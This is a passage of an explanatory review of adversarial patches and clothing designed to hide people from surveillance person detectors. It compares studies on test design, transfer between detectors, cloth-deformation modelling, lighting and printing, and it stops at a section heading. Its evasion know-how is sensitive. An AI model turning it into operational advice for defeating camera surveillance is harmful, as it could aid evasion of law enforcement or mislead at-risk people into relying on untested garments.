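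Their concern is partly practical. At least two of the five say that advocates had approached them hoping to use such methods in "high risk, real world contexts". They don't describe these contexts, but they warn that people who rely on a badly tested attack may face great danger. An error that changes average precision by a few points in a study could expose such a person to whoever is watching.

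They recommend testing people of different builds, including people from disproportionately surveilled groups, from the front, side and back. They also want publishers to require a clear statement of each trial's limits. One obstacle is that failed attacks may be unpublishable, so the literature probably overstates how often attacks succeed. They concede that better testing would also produce better attacks, which could help people evade law enforcement or be turned against the groups they were meant to protect.

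### Patches on a screen

Two garments are hard to compare fairly because a person never walks past a camera in quite the same way twice. Lian and colleagues avoid this problem by testing 23 attacks against 48 detectors in a driving simulator, which can repeat the weather, sun and camera position exactly. They include unaltered objects and random noise as controls. However, the streets, cameras and light in these tests are all simulated.

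In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) devised a repeatable test with a real camera. They stood life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed the patches on a flat screen in front of them, so that they could change the patch without moving the figure, camera or lights. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45 degrees to either side and from up to 20 degrees above and below. They used a blank screen and a patch of random noise as controls.

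Testing patches on a screen with cardboard people keeps pose, clothing, background, lighting and the patch's position constant, and it removes differences between prints. But a screen emits its own light, stays flat and shows colours that a fabric printer may not reproduce, and cardboard people don't walk or turn. Researchers can therefore use the test to rank patches, but not to determine a shirt's success rate.

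Bagley and colleagues' main measure is also an average, taken over the highest detection score in each frame. With a detection threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.4 could mean that the detector never finds the person, if every frame scores 0.4, or that it finds them in half the frames, if half score 0.1 and half score 0.7.

The results were erratic even under this much control. Computed patches tended to lose their effect as the camera moved away, but with large unexplained spikes. In the team's digital test, by contrast, the KU Leuven patch reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 24.97%, close to the 25.53% that Thys and colleagues had reported six years earlier. When real people held the patches, the detector still found the people in most of the shifted and rotated positions. The team also ran physical tests against detectors that had not been used to compute the patches, but wrote that the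 results "were not good enough to be reported", which leaves out the figures most relevant to an evader facing an unknown camera.

### What a surveillance test should report

For attacks meant to work on surveillance, Dela Cruz and colleagues ask for four things in their 2026 review. An evaluation should report whether the effect lasts over time, whether it holds across visible and thermal cameras, how it varies with camera and distance, and whether someone could realistically wear or carry the pattern. They arrange this as five stages:

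1. digital tests on single frames with one model
2. laboratory tests of a printed or wearable pattern at short range
3. changes of distance, camera and image signal processor, the component that turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture
4. success over many frames, measured on tracks and identities
5. visible and thermal cameras together, including patterns the wearer can switch on

They write that most papers cover the early stages and "far fewer cover all five", but they give no count. A check of the main figures in some recent papers is consistent with that description.

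| Paper | Source of the main figures | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|
| *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* (2026) | Patches pasted into still images | 1 |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches* (2026) | Patches pasted into two photograph collections, plus a physical demonstration | 1, and a little of 2 |
| Cao and colleagues (2025) | Patches pasted into nine photograph collections | 1 |
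| Bagley and colleagues (2025) | Pasted patches, then a screen with cut-outs at several distances | 1, 2 and part of 3 |
| Yuan and Zhang (2026) | Printed patches on signs and household objects, then computer reconstructions of real scenes | 2 and part of 3, without people |

The most striking of these figures is for the first stage, detection. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches*, a patch computed on YOLOv9 itself reduces that model's mean average precision to 6.95% on the Inria photographs. None of the main figures in the table measures whether a tracker lost someone or whether a thermal camera still detected them. For the later stages, Dela Cruz and colleagues cite a printable patch aimed at trackers and a heated garment aimed at visible and thermal cameras together.

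Not every deployment needs all five stages, since thermal results are irrelevant to a shop that has only colour cameras. The review's requirements do not cover the number of wearers or the miss rate without the garment, so a study could complete all five stages with one volunteer and no control test in ordinary clothes.

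## Does a pattern made against one detector fool another?

A pattern computed on one open detector often partly fools others. It usually lowers the scores they give its wearer, but the effect ranges from nearly complete to barely measurable, depending on the pair of models. Someone trying to evade unknown software has to rely on this effect.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) made an early systematic study of this question in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*. They computed patches against several detectors, pasted them onto people in photographs from COCO, a large public collection of labelled pictures, and tested every patch on every detector. The table gives some of their results as average precision in percent. A lower figure means a more effective patch.

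| Patch on each person | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Computed on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together | 17.5 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

The YOLOv2 patch transferred well. It was slightly more effective against Faster R-CNN than the patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself, although Thys and colleagues had reported poor transfer between the same two designs. The Faster R-CNN patch was much less effective against YOLOv3.

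The plain grey patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 82.2% to 50.0% just by covering part of the body. That is more than half of the drop that the YOLOv2 patch caused.

Transfer was much weaker on cloth. Wu and colleagues printed several patterns on shirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten locations. The shirts made to fool YOLOv2 succeeded against it about half the time, but "do not transfer well to other detectors". No pattern had been made against FCOS, which failed badly against posters of the YOLOv2 patch but performed well against the shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the shirts looked more like the clothes in its training pictures.

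### Why a pattern transfers at all

Two detectors with different weights can fail on the same pattern because they have learned similar things. Most of the open detectors in these studies learned what a person looks like from the same dataset, COCO, and many also share parts of their design. If both models use the same feature to recognise people, a pattern that weakens that feature lowers both scores.

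Wu and colleagues' results support this explanation. They retrained YOLOv2 from scratch, and the YOLOv2 patch worked at least as well on the new copy, leaving it at 7.5%, so the patch did not depend on one particular training run. The YOLOv3 patch was less effective on a retrained copy, which it left at 36.1%, compared with 17.8% for the original.

They also computed patches to hide horses and buses. When pasted onto people, each patch cut the average precision for "person" to 16.0%, compared with 35.8% for plain grey. The detector probably uses some of the same features for people, horses and buses. But the YOLOv2 poster did poorly when someone held it upside down, so not every busy print has this effect.

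*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* reports tests on 21 detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. In some series, patches computed on models that had been through more rounds of training against patches did less damage to ordinary models. The paper suggests a related explanation, that the internal activations of the two kinds of model had become less alike.

A pattern can also exploit quirks that only its surrogate has. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, treat this as overfitting to the surrogate. They start from a standard bound on a trained model's error:

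$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log (1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on $N$ training examples, $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error on new ones, $c$ measures the complexity of whatever the training adjusts, and the bound holds with probability $1-\sigma$. Ordinary training adjusts the detector, using photographs as examples. An attacker adjusts the patch instead, and each example is a photograph together with a detector. The attacker may have thousands of photographs but only one detector, so the patch can fit that detector very closely.

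### Making one surrogate stand in for many

*T-SEA* addresses this by varying the limited material the attacker has. In each round, it slightly changes the size, colours and angle of the photographs. It also randomly reweights the surrogate's layers, which produces a slightly different network each time, and sometimes blanks out a square of the patch so that the pattern cannot depend on one small area. The method requires full access to one model but no access to the target.

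The new method helped a great deal in the team's digital tests. A patch computed on YOLOv2 with the KU Leuven method left seven other detectors with a mean average precision of 36.46%, and the new method reduced this to 9.16%. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the figure fell from 57.19% to 40.28%. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered at least as much as the method, since the older method on YOLOv2 transferred better than the newer one on YOLOv3. The researchers could compare surrogates because they had all the target detectors, but an evader has to choose one without that information.

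### Newer, larger and differently built detectors

The detectors in *T-SEA* all date from 2020 or earlier. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested patterns on more recent detectors, rendering each pattern on the clothes of three-dimensional figures seen from above, as a roadside camera would show them. All the patterns in the table were made against YOLOv2 and tested on the smallest ("nano") versions of three newer models. The table shows recall in percent at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

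| Pattern computed on YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven patch | 92.00 | 96.65 | 95.43 |
| T-SEA | 95.43 | 97.62 | 94.67 |
| AdvReal, an earlier garment pattern | 82.86 | 85.88 | 92.57 |
| AdvSerial | 63.81 | 67.05 | 92.38 |

The AdvSerial pattern succeeded 89.71% of the time against YOLOv2 itself, but YOLOv12n, released in 2025, still found 92.38% of the people wearing it. The results don't include ordinary clothes for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the remaining misses the pattern caused. The older patterns had almost no effect on any of the three other detectors. The harder test is part of the reason, since the T-SEA pattern succeeded only 46.29% of the time here even against YOLOv2.

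The size of the target detector matters too. Bagley and colleagues tested patches made against YOLOv2 on five sizes of YOLOv5, on Faster R-CNN and on DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. The figures are average precision, with each detector's output on clean pictures counted as 100%.

| Target | Random noise | KU Leuven patch | Bagley and colleagues' SPAP-1 |
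|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 91.89 | 34.55 | 27.47 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 37.73 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 62.36 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 67.70 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88.40 | 80.65 | 78.26 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 68.86 |
| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 48.89 |

The better of these two patches was only about ten points more effective than random noise against the largest YOLOv5. Saying that a pattern "works on YOLOv5" therefore means little without the model's size. The result also suggests that the nano models in *AdvSerial* were easier to fool than larger versions would have been. Operators who analyse video on a server can run larger models than a camera can.

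Patterns transfer unevenly between detector families. In *AdvSerial*'s digital tests, a YOLOv5 pattern fooled YOLOv2 87.05% of the time, but YOLO patterns fooled Faster R-CNN only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time. Patterns computed on Deformable DETR, another transformer detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while YOLO patterns fooled Deformable DETR 16.19% to 61.90% of the time. *AdvSerial* attributes the asymmetry to differences in how the models produce and learn their bounding boxes. These figures need some caution because another table in the paper lists a 79.24% success rate for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN.

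*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports results more favorable to the attacker. Its patches, pasted flat onto photographs, kept mean average precision below 45% for every pairing of source and target among eight detectors. The table's heading and the accompanying text conflict over which axis lists the targets. If the text is correct, which seems more likely, a patch made against YOLOv2 left YOLOv8 at 12.35%, YOLOv9 at 15.67% and Faster R-CNN at 44.25%. The paper gives no results for a plain patch, so these figures include any effect of simply covering people. The paper also compares its method with five earlier ones, but its own figures in that comparison all come from patches tested on the detector they were made against, so they don't measure transfer.

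Other recent results fall between these extremes. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports a mean drop of about 0.37 in average precision across several YOLO designs, relative to reference patterns. Cao and colleagues report that their patches remain effective on YOLOv8, YOLO11 and the transformer detector RT-DETR2. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detection lowered YOLOv11's mean average precision only from 45.66% to 41.51%. Adding noise to the whole picture lowered it to 25.54%, but a person cannot do that by wearing a shirt.

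### Input size and threshold

Detectors usually resize each frame before analysing it. A torso 150 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame becomes 50 pixels wide if the detector shrinks the frame to 640 pixels, and about 33 if it shrinks the frame to 416. Fine details that mattered on the surrogate may be lost on the target. Wu and colleagues found that their Faster R-CNN patches were more effective when computed at a lower resolution than the one used for testing. *T-SEA* used smaller patches during training to favour large shapes that remain visible after shrinking.

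A transferred pattern also tends to lower the score without eliminating it, which makes the unknown confidence threshold more important. The real-world photographs in *AdvSerial* show this problem even without transfer, because the detector was YOLOv5n, the model the pattern was computed on. Of 525 photographs, 392 scored below 0.5, a success rate of 74.8%. But the scores averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0 to about 0.6, so at most about 59% of the photographs can have scored below 0.25, the default threshold in Ultralytics' software.

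### Computing a pattern on several detectors

Instead of varying one surrogate, an attacker can use several. This requires full access to each surrogate but still none to the target. If $L_m(p)$ is the loss on surrogate $m$, which is small when pattern $p$ fools it, there are two natural objectives for $M$ surrogates:

$$p_{\text{avg}} = \arg\min_{p} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m(p) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{worst}} = \arg\min_{p}\, \max_{m}\, L_m(p)$$

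The average objective minimises the mean loss across the surrogates, and the worst-case objective minimises the highest loss on any one surrogate. In an invented example, pattern A leaves the wearer with detection scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80 on three surrogates, and pattern B leaves 0.35 on each. A is better under the average objective (0.30 against 0.35), while B is better under the worst-case objective (0.35 against 0.80). At a detection threshold of 0.25, A hides the wearer from two of the detectors and B from none. At 0.40, A still hides the wearer from two, but B hides the wearer from all three.

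Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, use a weighted average and adjust the weights during training. Their update reduces the weight of the surrogates with the largest losses, the opposite of what a worst-case objective would do. The adjustment made little difference. Mean average precision on SSD, an older one-stage detector, was 32.08% with it and 32.18% without it. The table shows their results on COCO for all types of object, with bold figures for detectors that were not among the surrogates.

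| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| KU Leuven method, on YOLOv5 | 25.24 | **33.57** | **37.47** |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | **33.87** | 21.00 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | **32.08** |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | **28.15** | 28.30 | 29.03 |

A pattern trained against both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN did about five points better on SSD than one trained against YOLOv5 alone. But adding SSD to YOLOv5 brought no gain on Faster R-CNN. A second detector can also make the pattern less effective. In Wu and colleagues' table, adding Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 raised YOLOv3's average precision under attack from 18.1% to 39.0%. Training against a second detector helps if it pushes the pattern towards features that the target also uses. Otherwise it adds a constraint that doesn't help against the target.

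### Asking the target for its scores

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target and read its scores doesn't need a surrogate. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, called PatchBandit. It tries several small random variations of a patch, reads the score for each, and moves the patch towards those with lower scores. It also chooses where to put the patch, and enlarges it only when progress stalls.

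The attack counted as a success only if it lowered the score of the picture's most confidently detected type of object by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. By this strict standard, it succeeded on 77.5% of pictures with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer detector. The number of queries is less certain, since one table gives a median of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and another gives 49 for what appears to be the same setting.

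Each of these patches is made for a single picture, which is much easier than designing a garment. According to MohajerAnsari and colleagues, an earlier attack that produced one reusable patch took about 110,000 queries. Their own physical trial used a bottle and four camera set-ups. In one set-up, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle with a score of 0.81, though it put the box in the wrong place.

A person on the street can't see a surveillance detector's output, because any boxes and scores go to the operator's software. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call score-only access realistic for commercial detectors, which may be true of an online service that returns a score for each uploaded picture. On the street, the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the detector missed someone, because the system may not raise alarms for pedestrians at all, or someone may review the footage later. Even 49 queries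 would mean walking past in 49 differently printed shirts, with pose and light so constant that only the print could have changed the score. A vendor, an operator or a customer with the same product could run this kind of test much more easily.

### From several open models to an unknown one

If a pattern fools all eight open detectors in a test, its true success rate could still be as low as 69% at 95% confidence ($0.05^{1/8}$), which would mean failure on about three detectors in ten. Even that figure assumes the eight are a random sample of the detectors in use, and they are not. Seven of the eight detectors in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* belong to the YOLO family. All 21 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* also belong to it and were trained on COCO, so fooling all of them would be much weaker evidence than fooling 21 unrelated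 detectors.

Researchers mostly choose these models to compare their results with earlier papers. Cao and colleagues give this reason for their main set of detectors, as do Bagley and colleagues for YOLOv2. The *AdvSerial* team used YOLOv2 because it was the only target that all the earlier teams had released patterns for. This is sensible for ranking methods, but it doesn't make the models representative of those in cameras on sale.

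Published transfer figures may also be too high if researchers choose their best pattern after seeing the target results. If ten patterns all have a true success rate of 40% on some target, and a researcher tests each on 100 photographs, the best result will average about 47% through luck alone. Zhu and colleagues chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN after comparing the combinations on all three detectors, including SSD, so SSD was not a fully independent test. The two leading pairs were nearly tied, averaging 28.32% and 28.49%.

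An evader, by contrast, has only the surrogate's results to go on. Of Bagley and colleagues' two patches, SPAP-2 was stronger on YOLOv2, but an evader who chose it for that reason would have had the weaker patch against six of the seven other targets.

Most of the favourable transfer figures also come from digital tests. Wu and colleagues' shirts transferred poorly, and Bagley and colleagues judged their physical transfer results too weak to publish. An evader needs a printed pattern that works against a detector it wasn't made for, and testing printing and transfer separately doesn't show that a pattern can do both at once.

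A vendor's private training data makes it harder to predict whether a pattern will fool its detector. Wu and colleagues' patches also worked on detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a different public collection, and those detectors were less robust than the ones trained on COCO. A different training set therefore doesn't protect a detector by itself. But both collections consist of general photographs, while a vendor may have trained on years of footage from its own mounted cameras, perhaps shot at night and from above, so its model may rely on different features. Another vendor may have changed an open YOLO model only slightly, which would make YOLO a good surrogate. An outsider usually can't tell which is the case, or whether the vendor has retrained the model against known patterns. If a pattern fools several open models, it is reasonable to expect somewhat lower scores from an unknown one,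 but those results can't be used to estimate how often it would miss the wearer.

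## What do viewing angle, folds and light do to the pattern?

A pattern that fools a detector on a screen has to look much the same to a camera when worn. But the wearer turns, the cloth folds, and the colours depend on the ink and the light. Since 2020, researchers have dealt with this mainly by simulating bodies and cloth while they compute the pattern. Success rates have risen a great deal, though mostly in the designers' own tests.

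### Turning away from the camera

When a flat pattern turns away from the camera by an angle θ, its width in the picture shrinks to cos θ times the original, while its height stays the same. This effect is called foreshortening.

| Turn away from the camera | cos θ | Apparent width of a flat 40 cm pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 40 cm |
| 30° | 0.87 | 35 cm |
| 60° | 0.50 | 20 cm |
| 80° | 0.17 | 7 cm |

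A torso is roughly cylindrical, so turning also hides part of the pattern. If the pattern wraps a third of the way round, one edge begins to disappear from the camera's view once the wearer has turned 30°. At 60° a quarter of the pattern is hidden, and at 80° about 40%. Arms and bags can hide more. When a raised camera looks down at 30°, an upright pattern appears at 87% of its full height.

Turning a patch moderately away from the camera has only a limited effect by itself. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested a patch printed on flat paper that stops YOLOv3 from detecting nearby objects. The patch kept working when they turned or tilted it by up to about 40°. It failed when they rotated it by more than 20° in its own plane, roughly as a shirt rotates when its wearer leans sideways.

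### The Adversarial T-shirt

The KU Leuven patch was on stiff board. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) wanted a pattern that would still work on a shirt worn by someone walking, so they began by recording how a shirt deforms.

They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving about in it. Software located the corners where the squares meet, up to 8 by 16 of them, in each frame. By matching the corners between two frames, the team could see how far each point of the cloth had moved. They then needed a rule for the cloth between the corners, and used a thin-plate spline. In plain words, this treats the shirt as a thin, springy sheet pinned at the corners. When the pins move to their new positions, the rest of the sheet follows as smoothly as it can. For movement in one direction, the rule is

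$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(|p - p_i|), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

Here $\Delta(p)$ is how far the point $p = (x, y)$ moves, and $p_i$ is the position of corner $i$. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole sheet, and the sum adds a local bend around each corner. The team solved for the numbers $a$ and $c$ that put the corners where the camera had recorded them.

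Each deformation recorded this way became another random change applied while computing the pattern, so the pattern had to lower YOLOv2's person score on shirts wrinkled in many different ways.

For the digital test, the team pasted the pattern onto the shirts in 10 videos. For the physical test, they printed it on a white T-shirt and filmed 24 more videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. A frame in the digital test counted as a success only if YOLOv2 missed the wearer but found the companion in ordinary clothes. The table gives success rates against YOLOv2, in percent.

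| Pattern | Digital | Physical, all frames | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven method | 24 | 18 | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| New method without the spline | 48 | 37 | 39 | 36 | 34 |
| New method with the spline | 74 | 57 | 64 | 47 | 59 |

The 18% is for a shirt printed with a pattern that Xu and colleagues made by running the KU Leuven code on their own videos, not for the original cardboard patch. The gap between 37% and 57% is the better measure of what the cloth model adds, because the two patterns were otherwise made the same way.

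The team used a confidence threshold of 0.7, at which the detector still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing. At a lower threshold, the shirt's success rate could only have been the same or lower.

The shirt worked well up to about 20° from face-on, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30°. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to part of the pattern going out of view, which fits the cylinder calculation, since foreshortening at 30° narrows the pattern by only 13%. With the camera straight ahead, the rate was 63% for someone running on the spot, 53% for someone crouching and 32% for someone sitting, a pose that hides more of the shirt. Covering much of the print with a hand could also make the shirt fail. Busy surroundings made less difference, with rates of 73% in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads.

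A digital score can mislead a designer. In a side experiment, the team relaxed the smoothness penalty, which raised digital success to 82% but lowered success on cloth to 51%. They think real cameras did not capture the sharper pattern well.

### Patterns that cover the whole garment

Later teams used the T-shirt as a baseline. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues copied its pattern from the original paper, printed it and filmed people wearing it as they turned in a full circle (*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*). YOLOv2 detected them with an average precision of 1.000, the same as with random colours, although the shirt had some effect when the wearer faced the camera.

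From most angles, the camera sees only a piece of the patch, which Hu and colleagues call the "segment-missing problem." Repeating the patch all over the garment does not fully solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. In their digital test, the intact KU Leuven patch cut average precision to 0.352, while random pieces of a tiled version left it at 0.827.

Their solution, AdvTexture, is a cloth pattern in which any large enough piece lowers the person score by itself. They trained a network to generate cloth of any size, scoring pieces of the cloth. They then optimised a small repeating unit whose opposite edges match, so that no piece contains a seam. Random pieces of this cloth cut average precision to 0.362, nearly as low as the intact patch did.

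A tailor made the printed polyester into a T-shirt, a skirt and a dress. Three people wore each garment and turned slowly two metres from the camera. The team averaged the success rate over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Garment | Average success rate against YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 9.2% |
| Skirt | 28.7% |
| T-shirt | 77.1% |
| Dress | 89.3% |

The pattern worked close to 100% of the time from the front and back but less often from the sides, where the camera sees less cloth. The amount of body covered matters, and the skirt's poor result suggests that covering the upper body matters more than covering the hips and legs.

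A year later, the same group showed that AdvTexture's success rate depends heavily on how closely the detector's box must match the person to count as a detection. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested AdvTexture digitally against Faster R-CNN. It succeeded 99.98% of the time with the usual minimum overlap (IOU) of 0.5, but 21.73% at 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. The detector had nearly always drawn a box on the person, but the box was the wrong size. The 2022 trials with real clothes used the 0.5 minimum, so they may have counted many wearers as hidden when the detector had drawn a box on them.

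The 2023 paper's own design, AdvCaT, resembles ordinary camouflage and covers a T-shirt and trousers. The team computed it on three-dimensional models of clothed people seen from all sides, and sampled more often from the angles at which the detector still did well. Simulating wrinkles was awkward because clothes are made from flat pieces. If software warps the flat cutting pattern, a colour from the back can cross an edge and end up on a sleeve. The team therefore made a second map of the shirt, in which edges that meet at a seam are neighbours, and warped that instead.

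On real clothes filmed from three metres, AdvCaT evaded Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of frames, where any box with an IOU of at least 0.1 counted as a detection. A version computed without simulated deformation evaded it in 19.27% of frames, and random camouflage in 0%. The three actors who wore the clothes were all between 175 and 178 centimetres tall, so the trial provides little evidence about how the pattern sits on other builds.

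### What later tests found at the same angles

*AdvTiles*, published in August 2026, compares success rates on rendered figures by viewing angle. The table shows some of these rates in percent, with 0° presumably the front view.

| Pattern | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 24.0 | 14.1 | 49.3 | 29.5 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| KU Leuven patch | 6.1 | 2.9 | 26.0 | 11.8 | 16.8 | 35.2 |
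| AdvCaT | 49.0 | 19.6 | 77.0 | 37.2 | 44.9 | 66.5 |
| AdvTiles | 98.3 | 97.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

AdvCaT does far worse here than in its designers' tests. At 45° it beats random camouflage by only 5.5 points, and from a camera 30° above, its 15.1% is slightly below the 16.4% for random camouflage. Some of this may be due to the detector rather than the angle, because the comparison appears to use YOLOv5, while AdvCaT's designers optimised their patterns against Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and Deformable DETR.

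In the rendered scenes, the detector also misses about half the figures wearing random camouflage when they are seen from the side. That pattern wasn't designed to fool it, so the scenes themselves are hard for the detector. In the paper's physical test, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect at any angle, AdvTiles clothing succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles, and AdvCaT's success rate varied widely.

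Much of AdvTiles' advantage over older patches comes from covering the whole outfit. Repeating the older patches across the whole outfit raised their success rate against YOLOv5 from 12.6% to 62.1% for the KU Leuven patch and from 41.2% to 94.6% for T-SEA, compared with 97.5% for AdvTiles.

In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated a man walking in a printed hat, shirt and trousers, modelled how the shirt and trousers fold, and then had the outfit made. In 200 video clips, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in an average of 86.2% of frames. The average was 61.7% without the hat's pattern, and 56.6% with patterns computed without the cloth simulation. The hat covers little of the body, so its effect suggests that the detector relies heavily on the head.

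They also ran the recordings through detectors they had not used to compute the pattern. The success rate was 84.1% on YOLOv8, 80.9% on YOLOX, 69.6% on SSD and 62.8% on Deformable DETR. These rates are much higher than Wu and colleagues found when they tested transfer with real shirts in 2019. However, the main results give no rate for ordinary clothes in the same clips, so it is uncertain how much the pattern itself contributed.

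For raised cameras, Zhou and colleagues have only digital results, because they could not control the camera's elevation precisely when filming.

| Pattern | 40° above | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCaT | 21.0 | 40.3 | 43.8 | 58.2 |
| AdvTexture | 67.1 | 80.6 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 87.2 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 95.7 |

The older patterns probably seemed more effective at steeper angles because YOLOv3 struggles with people seen from almost overhead, whatever they wear. The patterns themselves are unlikely to work better at those angles, since less of the clothing is visible. The new pattern also had an advantage because its designers had computed it for this range of elevations.

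In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the stiffness of the cloth hardly affected earlier patterns. AdvTexture scored 79.9% on denim, 80.1% on cotton and 83.7% on chiffon, and AdvCaT stayed between 38% and 40%. These figures do not support the researchers' claim that earlier patterns degrade substantially when the fabric changes.

Two other recent papers report that their clothing works across a wider range of viewing conditions. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed the clothing in *VFACamou* for drone cameras, whose viewpoint and lighting change continuously. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes filming groups of two to four volunteers from all sides at 2 to 15 metres, with ordinary and randomly patterned clothes as controls.

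### Real light and simulated light

Most of these teams simulate lighting by changing the brightness or colour of pictures. Schack and colleagues checked whether these edits match real changes in lighting. They placed the paper patch indoors among a bottle, a cup, a plant and a few other objects, and lit the scene with a colour-changing bulb. They then tried to reproduce each lighting change in software, and trained a small neural network to find the closest match.

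The real and simulated coloured light could look alike but give different results. In one pair of pictures, YOLOv3 reached a mean average precision of 0.40 under the real light but only 0.14 under the simulated light, so the patch was much more effective in the simulation. Under real light, the patch stopped working over a wide band of hues, roughly from blue to magenta, whereas changing the hue in software had only a slight effect.

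This is probably partly because a lamp does not change every colour in the same way. Red and green inks both reflect little blue light, so both look nearly black under a blue bulb and the contrast between them disappears. A digital hue shift moves every colour the same distance around the colour wheel, so the two inks stay distinct.

With the camera's exposure fixed, the patch also stopped working when strong light turned the brightest parts of the picture pure white. As a simplified example, if two neighbouring colours have brightness values of 180 and 240 on a scale that ends at 255, doubling the light makes the camera record both as 255, and that part of the pattern disappears. Making the scene darker had little effect, and the digital version of the patch worked at every brightness tested.

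The experiment used paper, a still scene and a patch placed beside its target, so its figures don't apply directly to clothes. But the warning about simulated light applies to papers such as *AdvTiles*, which generates its rain, dusk and night scenes with software.

Tests on clothes have mostly compared indoor and outdoor results. Xu and colleagues' shirt scored 64% indoors and 47% outdoors, a drop they attribute partly to changing light. AdvCaT scored 86.46% indoors and 85.42% outdoors. Neither comparison isolates lighting, because the background changed as well.

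### Print and knit

Colours printed on cloth differ from those on a screen. Xu and colleagues printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt, photographed them with a phone and fitted a formula that predicts the photographed colour from the digital one. They used this formula instead of the non-printability penalty, which they found hard to tune. The AdvCaT team did the same with 729 colours. Each formula applies to one combination of printer, fabric, camera and light, so another camera may record the same ink differently.

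Zhou and colleagues avoided part of the problem by limiting each garment to six colours that their printer could reproduce. They then used heat to transfer the print to polyester.

In patterned knitwear, the colour comes from the yarn, so each stitch has a single colour, and a design normally uses only a few yarns. If the knit has three stitches per centimetre, a pattern 40 centimetres wide is 120 stitches across, which is far coarser than a print. A loose knit also stretches more over the chest and shoulders. Dyed yarn keeps its colour when stretched, however, whereas a surface print can open up and show the cloth beneath.

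A pattern with coarse detail or few colours can still be effective. Detectors usually shrink each frame, which would often erase single stitches anyway, and Zhou and colleagues' six-colour clothes worked well when filmed. In digital tests, Schack and colleagues found that heavy blurring cancelled their patch's effect, but reducing the number of colours in the picture did not weaken it. However, they reduced the colours across the whole picture, and the colourful patch kept a large share of those that remained, so a knitter choosing six yarns faces a stricter limit than their test imposed.

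These results make it plausible that a pattern designed for yarn could work, but the success rates from Xu, Hu, Zhou and their colleagues are all for printed cloth. The claim about Cap_able's knitwear comes from the company itself. Independent researchers could film the same people in a knitted garment, a printed copy of it and a plain jumper to separate the effect of the knit from that of the pattern.

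## What does the camera itself do to the pattern?

A detector receives only a picture of the garment, and every step in making that picture removes some detail or changes some colours. The steps differ between cameras, so the same shirt in the same light can hide its wearer on one camera but not another.

### From the lens to the detector

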